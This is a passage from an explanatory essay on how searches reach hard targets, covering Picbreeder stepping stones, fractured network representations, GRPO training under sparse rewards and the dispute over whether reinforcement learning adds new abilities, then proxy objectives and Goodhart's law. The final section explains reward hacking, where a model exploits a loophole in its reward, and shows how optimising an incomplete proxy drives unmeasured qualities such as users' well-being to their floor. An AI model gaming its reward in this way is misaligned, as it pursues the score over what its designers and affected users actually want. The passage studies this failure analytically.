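| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The score was of some use. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for Simple and let evolution adjust only the five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

Even the successful runs produced clumsy networks. Woolley and Stanley estimate that those for Simple and Crescent had two to four times as much structure as the originals. They blame the score for this too, because it rewards any small change that makes part of the picture look more like the target, so the network gains a separate piece for each patch instead of a rule for the whole picture. The ten final Skull networks shown in the paper, by contrast, had only 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original, so those searches stalled before they had built enough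 structure.

### Targets chosen after the event

Some of these failures do not fit the stepping-stone explanation. Simple was a random picture from the first generation, so it had no ancestors that a run could discard for scoring badly, yet six runs still missed it. Warp took only five generations on Picbreeder, and its breeder would have looked at about 75 pictures, but no run found it in millions of attempts.

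Choosing the targets after the search makes them look easier to reach than they were. Shuffling a pack of cards once always produces some order, but a second shuffle is very unlikely to produce the same one. Similarly, five generations of breeding always end in some picture, but a vast number of other pictures could have been reached in as few generations.

The Skull's 74 generations also exclude the breeding that led to other pictures. Earle and colleagues have records of 9,758 published pictures, and human sessions averaged about 22 generations. If each published picture took one average session, visitors looked at about 3.2 million pictures, which is similar to the budget of a single automatic run.

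Woolley and Stanley say that anyone trying to breed the Skull from scratch would find it virtually impossible, and that visitors who came to Picbreeder with a target in mind often found the site frustrating. For any reasonable $\alpha$, then, the Skull was also outside the human breeders' reachable set, although Picbreeder users happened to find it once.

They answer that the Skull was never the real achievement. Picbreeder kept producing interesting pictures, including a dolphin, a penguin and an octopus, and they argue that an algorithm deserves credit for this even if it can't repeat any one of them: "Once, after all, is enough for nature." This is a good defence of Picbreeder as a source of surprises, but it replaces the original claim with a different one. An engineer who needs a bridge can't use a different invention instead, however good it is. The experiment doesn't test the new claim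 either, because nobody counted the interesting pictures that the automatic runs produced while failing to reach the target.

### Whether the breeders had an objective

Picbreeder's visitors favoured symmetry and pictures that looked like something, and some arrived with goals of their own, so one could describe the site as a search with thousands of unstated objectives. Woolley and Stanley accept that individuals had goals, but reply that the visitors, who kept branching off one another's work, had no single goal in common.

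Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 2,000 sessions per run. The team measured how well the best pictures matched 1,824 names of common objects, and how widely the whole collection varied in appearance and in meaning. (Higher is better on all three measures.)

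| Who chose the pictures | Match with common objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Random choice has no objective, and it did worst on all three measures, so the lack of a target can't by itself explain Picbreeder's success. The visitors' taste must also have contributed a lot. The model was instructed to evolve pictures that resembled familiar real-world objects, and even with this goal, though a very broad one, it came close to the human collection on some measures. Giving the model many personalities helped most with variety, but part of that gain may not be real, because 10% to 20% of the pictures were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret.

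The experiment also gives some support to Lehman and Stanley's argument. When the team replaced a quarter of the model's selection decisions with random ones, variety rose and the match with common objects did not fall. Following a useful preference a little less strictly can therefore help.

### Whether a better score would help

An obvious objection to the 2011 experiment is that its score was crude, giving nearly the same value to very different bad pictures. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the score counts an error of 0.5 as 0.92 and an error of 1 as 0.99, so halving the error on a completely wrong pixel barely improves the score.

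Woolley and Stanley reply that a better image-matching score would make things worse. The Eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise them more heavily. The one run that reproduced the Eye went through pictures that looked increasingly like it, and took 4,840 generations, compared with 12 for the visitor who first produced it.

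They are right about those ancestors, but the ancestors show only the route the breeders took. Other routes to the same picture may exist, and a smoother score might guide a search along one of them. If "stepping stone" means any ancestor of the final design, as it does in some of the literature, every search that works by small changes needs stepping stones, and the first step of the argument is true by definition. In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) try to make the term more precise by mapping the paths of searches as networks.

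A score can also reward something other than overall resemblance. One that compared left-right symmetry would have favoured some of the Skull's ancestors, but a designer would have had to know in advance that symmetry was a good place to start. Woolley and Stanley are right about the more general point that closeness to a goal isn't guaranteed to be a useful guide to the steps that lead there, though it can be, as it was in the medium maze.

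### Keeping designs that score badly

A search can keep an unusual design that scores low if the design competes only with others like it. Quality diversity algorithms do this by keeping the best design found of each of many different kinds. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of recreating pictures that people had bred, and reported that this approach far outperformed ordinary objective-based search at matching them.

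The search still measured similarity to a target while letting more unpromising designs survive. This supports the claim that searches throw away useful stepping stones, but it also shows that a designer can prevent this without giving up the goal.

The comparison has a limit that is common in this line of research. According to *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023), most studies compare methods that preserve variety with a search on one objective, and few compare them with methods that use several objectives, such as lexicase selection.

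### Gradient descent draws the skull

The strongest evidence against the argument's conclusion comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Lehman and Stanley helped to write. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the Skull and two other Picbreeder pictures, a butterfly and an apple. They rearranged each original network into layers, connected every neuron to all the neurons in the next layer, and replaced the weights with random ones. They then used gradient descent to reduce the squared error over all the pixels. After 100,000 steps, the networks' pictures looked the same as the originals.

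So a search guided only by closeness to the target can reach the Skull. This isn't limited to pictures, since AI systems have solved open mathematical problems that people chose as targets in advance. The fourth step of the argument is therefore false as a general statement about objectives, though it may still hold for evolutionary searches that receive only one number per picture.

The extra connections also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the Skull's original sparse wiring, all three attempts got stuck far from the target.

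### The same picture from a different network

Kumar and colleagues then compared the insides of the networks. Each network takes only a position as input, so any neuron's outputs across all positions form a picture. In the bred Skull network, most of these pictures were symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

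A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a picture has brightness $x^2$ at position $x$. One network computes $wx^2$ with $w = 1$. Another computes $ax^2$ on the left and $bx^2$ on the right, with $a = b = 1$. Both produce the same picture, so they have the same loss. But raising $w$ to 1.5 brightens both sides equally, while raising $a$ to 1.5 brightens only the left and makes the picture asymmetric.

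Kumar and colleagues did the same with the real networks by changing one weight at a time. In the bred Skull, some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye, and in the bred apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the networks trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. The team chose which examples to print, trying to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

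According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a network trained towards a fixed objective tends to store one idea in several disconnected pieces and to mix up things that should vary independently. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which stores each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart.

Gradient descent can produce the Skull, but it may be unable to reach the networks that draw it in an orderly way. The stepping-stone argument then becomes a claim about which kind of network a search reaches, rather than which pictures. The loss gives orderly and disorderly networks the same score if they draw the same picture, so the path of the search determines which kind it finds. On Picbreeder, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull, and nothing led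 it to learn symmetry first.

The difference matters to someone who wants to turn the skull into another face, or who needs a larger network to learn new tasks or handle unfamiliar inputs, but not to someone who only wants to print the skull. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the distinction formally: two networks can be equivalent on everything one observes and still behave differently once someone intervenes on them.

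The evidence that large models have this problem is less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it used separate mechanisms for one skill. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it learned a single method or covered more cases with separate ones.

It is also unclear why the bred networks were so orderly. Breeding differed from gradient descent in several ways: NEAT started with tiny networks, people preferred symmetrical pictures, and there was no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the missing target matters more than NEAT, because NEAT produced bloated networks when it had a fixed target in the 2011 experiment. But that inference rests on 26 successful runs with three simple pictures, and a large network is not necessarily fractured.

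### Orderly networks with a fixed target

Earle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search must give up its target to find orderly networks. They examined a network that draws a skull, which a vision-language model had bred. Changing the network's weights altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left a recognisable skull, although no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth. The model had been looking for familiar objects, so a broad goal did not prevent the search from finding a fairly orderly network. But the skull was cruder than the one people had bred. It also came from NEAT, so any difference from networks trained by gradient descent could again be due to the algorithm rather than the goal.

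In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept gradient descent and the fixed target but changed the network. They repeatedly removed neurons that behaved much like others in the same layer, then continued training. To score the result, they changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Their best networks passed this test for 18% of weights on the skull, 28% on the butterfly and 24% on the apple, compared with 63%, 86% and 57% for the Picbreeder originals. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero, even though they kept the same number of weights. Scores also fell when a network had more or fewer layers than the best number, which differed between pictures. The wiring therefore affects which kind of solution gradient descent reaches, but changing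 it closed less than half of the gap to the Picbreeder originals, on a measure that depends on another model's judgement.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. Lehman and Stanley worked on this paper too. The method trains a second, small network to compress the activity of the main one and then reconstruct it. The main network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

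where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error on the picture, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error of the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In one version, the second network has to squeeze each neuron's pattern of 65,536 pixels through two numbers. Regular patterns survive this better than irregular ones, so the main network has a reason to produce them.

On the butterfly, successful runs produced visibly more regular and symmetrical neurons than ordinary gradient descent did. The method failed with some random seeds, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that an open-ended search like Picbreeder, which Kumar and colleagues had suggested might be necessary, may not be needed. They still think the path matters, but a fixed target with an additional term may be enough to change it.

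They also tested whether the method had a practical benefit, using division modulo 97. A small network built like a language model, trained on half of the 9,312 problems, first memorises them and only much later learns to solve the other half. With weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. The fastest version of the new method cut this to 8,000.

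Some of that gain may have little to do with learning what good internal patterns look like. In another version, which took 13,000 steps, the team also tried a second network with fixed random weights. Even this cut the time to 33,000 steps, perhaps because any narrow bottleneck discourages the main network from treating each problem as a separate case.

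## Solutions too rare to be sampled and rewarded

Gradient descent could draw the skull because every pixel of every attempt had an error it could reduce. On many tasks, an attempt gets no reward unless it succeeds completely. A search on such a task can start where every score within one step is 0, as the searches from designs 0 and 1 in the row of ten did.

Researchers in evolutionary robotics call this the bootstrap problem. Suppose a robot has to pick up balls and drop them in a basket, and its score is the number of balls in the basket after two minutes. The first generation consists of random neural networks, most of which make the robot spin or drive into a wall. A few may bring it to a ball, but they also score 0, so selection chooses parents at random. If one random network in 10 million would deliver a ball, and mutation without useful selection does no better than random sampling,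 a run of 250,000 evaluations has about a 2.5% chance of finding one.

This score ranks the controllers correctly, since one that delivers a ball beats one that doesn't. It isn't deceptive, because it doesn't steer the search in any direction. Designers often work around this by giving credit for approaching a ball, or by starting with an easier task, such as dropping a ball the robot already holds. Both remedies require knowing what an early step towards success looks like, and a badly chosen partial score can create dead ends like those in the mazes.

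### Groups in which every answer fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can have the same problem, because the model learns from answers that it generates itself. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_i$ of 1 or 0, GRPO computes an advantage for each answer, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as

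$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards for that question don't change the model at all. The same thing happens when all 16 are right, but then the model already solves the question reliably.

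If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups with any signal | Average number of groups until the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 625 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

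A question with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 that appears ten times in training has only a 1.6% chance of ever producing a signal.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to find paths through a network of points and gets a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 for an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is then the same as in supervised training on the correct paths that the model has just sampled, so if it has sampled none, it has nothing to train on. But they also point out that the samples change as the model improves, so it can discover correct paths that were missing from its original training data.

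### What a perfect optimiser would do

Training might miss a rare answer because the objective doesn't favour it, or because the optimiser never finds out that it does. A common objective makes it possible to calculate the difference. It is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

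Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, give the policy that maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other policy scores as high as $\pi^*$.

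Suppose the base model gives the only correct answer to a question a probability of one in a million, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor $e^{1/0.1}$ is about 22,000, so the answer's probability should rise to about 2.2%. The usual measure of reach is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With 256 samples, the chance of solving this question should rise from 0.026% to 99.6%.

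GRPO can reinforce the answer only after sampling it, which happens once in 62,500 groups of 16. So although the objective favours the answer, training on this question will almost certainly never make it more likely. If $\beta$ were 1, the objective would favour multiplying the answer's probability by only 2.7. Even a perfect optimiser would then leave it at about three in a million, so the objective itself would keep the answer out of reach.

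The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exact optimum therefore never lowers the chance of solving the question, however many attempts the model gets. According to a theorem in an earlier version of the paper, which Lee and colleagues quote, standard RLVR can't raise a correct answer's probability above the detection threshold if it is below that threshold in the base model. The current version omits this theorem and shows instead that the exact optimum can bring rare answers within practical reach.

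If a trained model can no longer solve some questions, the penalty formula doesn't explain why. Real training uses only a few samples, shares the same weights across all questions, and can collapse onto a few correct answers. Test questions are also usually absent from training, so the objective doesn't measure the model's performance on them.

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the penalty. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, pass@256 was 70.8% before reinforcement learning, 71.4% after GRPO with the penalty and 70.1% after GRPO without it. These differences are small, but they give no sign that the penalty kept the model from solving more problems.

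### The dispute over new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues started the main dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but that the base models caught up when both had many. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Liu, Diao and colleagues soon argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training, with measures to keep the answers varied, does produce new solutions.

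Wu and colleagues compared which questions ProRL's models solved before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question in the main comparisons. For ProRL-1.5B-v2, both versions solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original had not, but failed 175 that the original had solved. Losses also exceeded gains in the seven other comparisons of models, although some of those differences, such as 3 gained and 4 lost, are too small to mean much.

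Some gains that look like new abilities disappear with more attempts. On a set of dice puzzles, the base model solved none with four attempts each, while an earlier ProRL model solved 18% with one. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved them all. On a task about counting legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. Other gains remained, as on a planning task called boxnet, where the trained model still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

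Format also affects these comparisons. The base model often gave a usable answer that the checking program rejected, for example because it wrote a fraction in a different notation. ProRL's models had trained on these kinds of puzzles, so they had learned the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before scoring them. Otherwise, some of what a model learned about format would have counted as new reasoning ability.

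When a model gets very many attempts, lucky guesses start to matter. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each and nearly all of them with 8,192. A high pass@k on such problems with that many attempts is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason its way to the answer. This matters less for the overall counts of 48 and 175, which include many questions whose answers are harder to guess.

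ProRL's "base model" had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore measures what another round of reinforcement learning added, not what the method could do for a model that had never seen such reasoning.

### Skills that a model has never combined

Experiments on artificial tasks can control what a model knows before reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying them in that order turns 41862 into 18624 and then 48624. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds, and the model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

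Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then trained them all with GRPO. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of 150 new problems that the model solved within 64 attempts before GRPO. The second is its accuracy with one attempt after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
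| First operation, 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, 300 mixed examples | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 mixed examples | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| Both operations, 300 mixed examples | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

Eight of the nine starting points with no success in the first test stayed at zero. All nine with some success improved, though one had almost no room to. Being able to perform each operation almost perfectly on its own was not enough for the two Qwen models.

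The exception is Gemma, which knew both operations separately and went from 0% to 48%. Qu found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those only once, about 1 in 21,000 attempts succeeded. These few successes seem to have been enough, because learning to combine the operations on one string helps with other strings. The calculation for a single question can therefore be too pessimistic. A model can learn to solve a question it has never solved if it sometimes solves others that require the same skill.

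*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports much less improvement on a harder task. A model saw three pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The programming language had 119 basic operations, and the models could not use it at all before training. After supervised training on single operations, 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step tasks produced no correct programs. None of the four GRPO configurations raised pass@64 above 1%.

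Supervised examples raised pass@64 when GRPO could not, to about 18% with 100 well-chosen two-step programs and about 34% with 250. GRPO then added 2.1 percentage points to one model that had started at 20.4%, but this advantage was no longer detectable with 512 attempts. A shortage of rewards can't fully explain why GRPO helped so little here, since the model was already solving some of the tasks. Giving partial credit for partly correct programs made no detectable difference.

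The two studies differ in how much a model can learn from one success about other problems. Qu's models had only two operations to combine, while Ma and Anand's had to find the right pair among thousands. Ma and Anand also suggest that some earlier studies found larger gains because the tasks used skills that had probably appeared in the models' original training. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and acknowledge that they didn't test reasoning with exploration and backtracking.

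*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO training on single skills with GRPO training on tasks that combine them. Training on the combined tasks substantially improved performance on them, but training on single skills did not reliably help. Training on single skills rewards a model for performing each skill, but never for choosing the right sequence of skills.

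### Rare answers made of common steps

A long solution can be extremely rare even if every step is fairly likely. Suppose a solution needs 20 good decisions, and the base model makes each one with probability 0.5. The whole solution has a probability of about one in a million. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the solution's probability rises to 12%.

Training on the long problem would almost never produce a reward. But on a shorter problem that needs five such decisions, the model succeeds 3% of the time, so 40% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If what it learns there carries over, it can then solve the long problem without ever having sampled a solution to it before. Whether skills carry over this way is central to the dispute. They did for Gemma but mostly did not on Ma and Anand's grids.

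Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the decisions that reinforcement learning changes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. The models differed at only about 4% of positions, and inserting the trained model's choices there raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%.

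Part of the gain came from the trained model's habit of beginning with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, and the later choices added another 5.2 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It helped on easier problems but not consistently on the AIME, so at least on hard problems, reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's likely answers even likelier.

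With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. Most of the gain in accuracy was therefore compatible with greater reach. (The mixture is expensive, because both models have to run at every step.)

Reinforcement learning may rearrange existing skills more easily than it introduces rare ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studies agents that work through a computer's command line. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning usually stayed rare afterwards, and the paper concludes that training mainly changed how the agents selected and combined skills they already had.

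### Supplying the first successes

If a model never produces a correct answer, it can be trained on one from another source. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same starting model and maths questions. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six tests, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On the Minerva test, the DAPO model led by 41% to 36% with one attempt, but the supervised model led by 67% to 55% with 256.

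The two methods used the same questions but different information. Supervised training copies worked solutions, so the model learns something even from questions it has never solved. DAPO uses only the final answer, to check what the model produces. The comparison shows that the starting model could learn to solve more questions, but part of the gain came from the worked solutions.

Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. They sampled 256 answers per training question to find the questions that a model rarely or never solved. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these questions, and the weaker model trained on the solutions before continuing with GRPO. Over three rounds, each of five models received only 60 to 103 worked solutions.

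The new method raised pass@256 over the base models by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the five models and three maths tests, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed 256 times on a test problem, the new method solved 226. Plain RLVR's results varied widely, from a fall of 18.2 points for a Llama model on one test to a rise of 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on another. On two of the three tests, plain RLVR gave Qwen3-8B a higher pass@256 than the new method did. Plain RLVR can therefore extend a model's measured reach, but not reliably.

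The experiment did not include models that received the worked solutions without the later reinforcement learning, so it can't separate their effects. The base scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek reported 86% accuracy on the 2024 AIME for one of the five models, but in Cai and colleagues' tests the same model solved none of those problems with one attempt and 17% with 256 attempts. Something in the test conditions, perhaps a short limit on answer length, must have held it back, so some of the improvement may come from learning to work under those conditions.

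A question that goes unsolved in 256 attempts may still give some signal. Cai and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 17% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one correct answer.

Examples can also help without becoming training targets. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) initially put two worked examples in front of half of the training questions, then gradually reduced that share to zero. They tested this on Q, a programming language that is rare in public code. Before training, the model solved no test problems without examples and 0.4% with them. In the final test, which included no examples, the model trained with plain GRPO solved 5.0% of the problems, and the one trained with GRPO and temporary examples solved 26.3%. Plain GRPO had mostly taught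 the model to write valid code, which rose from 3% to 89% of its answers, but that code seldom solved the whole problem.

The temporary examples change which programs the model samples, and therefore which rewards it receives, but not which programs earn a reward. They do not always help. With a different training algorithm, they lowered accuracy on a matrix task from 8.7% to 1.7%.

### Frontier models and the proofs of 2026

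Most of these experiments used models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Developers of the strongest models can train much larger ones for longer and on many more tasks. This could matter a great deal if progress on easier problems makes harder ones solvable, because each stage of training would then produce the first successes that the next stage could reward. Longer training could also do more damage. In a study by Wu and colleagues, a small model's pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88% to 80% over 300 steps of DAPO. These experiments show that both gains and losses are possible, but not which would be larger at a greater scale.

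Frontier systems have reached solutions that no human had written down, so they could not have copied the finished arguments from their training data. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, published by The Decoder, reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October.

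But a proof can be new to mathematics and still be within the base model's reach in the sense of the RLVR dispute. A base model gives some probability to every string of text, including proofs that nobody has found. We can't tell from the proof alone whether the base model's probability was high enough for a search to find it, or how much reinforcement learning raised that probability.

The amount of search makes the answer even harder to infer. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. With so many attempts and a reliable way to check them, a system can find arguments that any one attempt would almost never produce. The agents can also build on partial results, which a count of independent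 attempts doesn't capture.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the model as it was before that training the same tools, number of agents and amount of time. If it also found the proofs, reinforcement learning would have saved time but not been necessary. If it failed, they would still need to find out whether the trained model had learned new mathematical skills or only how to keep working productively for days. Outside researchers can't run this test because they have no access to the models.

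## What proxies for hard-to-measure outcomes leave out

A program can check a proof or the answer to a maths problem, so rewards based on these checks come close to measuring the true outcome. But no program can quickly check whether a news feed is good for its readers, or whether an experienced engineer would accept a design. For the many outcomes like these, whoever sets the objective has to use a proxy that measures only part of what they want.

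### Exploits and excluded designs

A proxy can accept bad designs and reject good ones. Suppose an employer hires clerks by typing speed. If a fast typist can't spell, the employer will notice within days. But if the best clerk among the applicants types slowly, the employer never sees that person's work and has no reason to think the test failed.

Most of the literature on bad proxies is about exploits, which are designs that score well on the proxy but badly on the true outcome. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit a loophole in its reward. Reward hacking is one form of Goodhart's law.

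Goodhart's law can apply even when the proxy has no loophole to exploit. Suppose a design's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent random measurement error, and both follow the same normal distribution around zero. If the winning design scores 4, the best estimate of its true quality is only 2, because high scores usually include some positive error. A design with a true quality of 3 and no error scores 3 and loses, even though it is probably better than the winner.

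When a search returns only the top-scoring design and that design is an exploit, the user gets none of the better designs. But good designs can also lose to one that is merely acceptable. The user is then probably satisfied, and nobody looks for the designs that scored lower. Because exploits appear in the output and excluded designs don't, published cases are mostly about exploits, whichever error is more common.

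### Why unmeasured qualities disappear

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to the qualities that a proxy omits. In their model, the designer cares about $L$ qualities, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and the model makes four assumptions:

- The true outcome $U(s)$ rises whenever any quality rises.
- The qualities share limited resources. A design is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every quality.
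- Each quality $s_i$ has a floor $b_i$, below which it can't go.
- The proxy depends on only some of the qualities and rises with each of them. The optimiser keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a design, every quality missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted quality were still above that value. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the optimiser could use to improve a measured quality and so raise the proxy, which means the search could not have settled on that design.

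Suppose a designer has nine units to divide among three qualities, none of which can be negative. The true outcome is the product of all three, but the proxy is the product of the first two.

| Division of the nine units | Proxy | True outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 20.25 | 0 |

As the proxy rises, the true outcome first rises from 7 to 27, the best possible result with nine units, and then falls to zero. A designer who checked only the first three designs would conclude that the proxy was reliable.

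The last design is an exploit, and it is the only one a perfect optimiser would return. A design needs some of the third quality to have a true outcome above zero, but any design with some of it scores less than 20.25. The excluded family therefore contains every design with a true outcome above zero.

A quality can also fall to its floor without harm. If the true outcome were the sum of the three qualities, moving a unit from the third to the first would leave the total at 9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, changing a design far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of possible designs with $U(s) \ge u$ must be closed and bounded for every level $u$. Optimising any incomplete proxy can then push the true outcome below any level, provided that an omitted quality has a low enough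 floor. The condition tends to hold when each quality has diminishing returns on the resources it uses.

The main example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true outcome is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the proxy includes only those. As the system optimises the proxy, the true outcome rises at first, then levels off and falls. This happens whichever two of the four the proxy includes.

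The best design in this example has 5 of each quality, for a total of 20. The design that scores highest on the proxy has about 7.1 of each measured quality and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1, so optimising the proxy causes a limited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also present the example as a case of their second theorem, but it doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing a quality below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, and this wouldn't help raise the proxy.

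### When unmeasured qualities survive

The theorem depends on the qualities competing for resources. Suppose that the first two qualities share six units and the third has three of its own that can't be used for the others. Lowering the third quality then frees nothing for the first two, so the search ends with three units of each of those and whatever amount of the third it started with. Designs that differ only in the third quality get the same proxy score, and which one the search returns depends on the optimiser or on chance.

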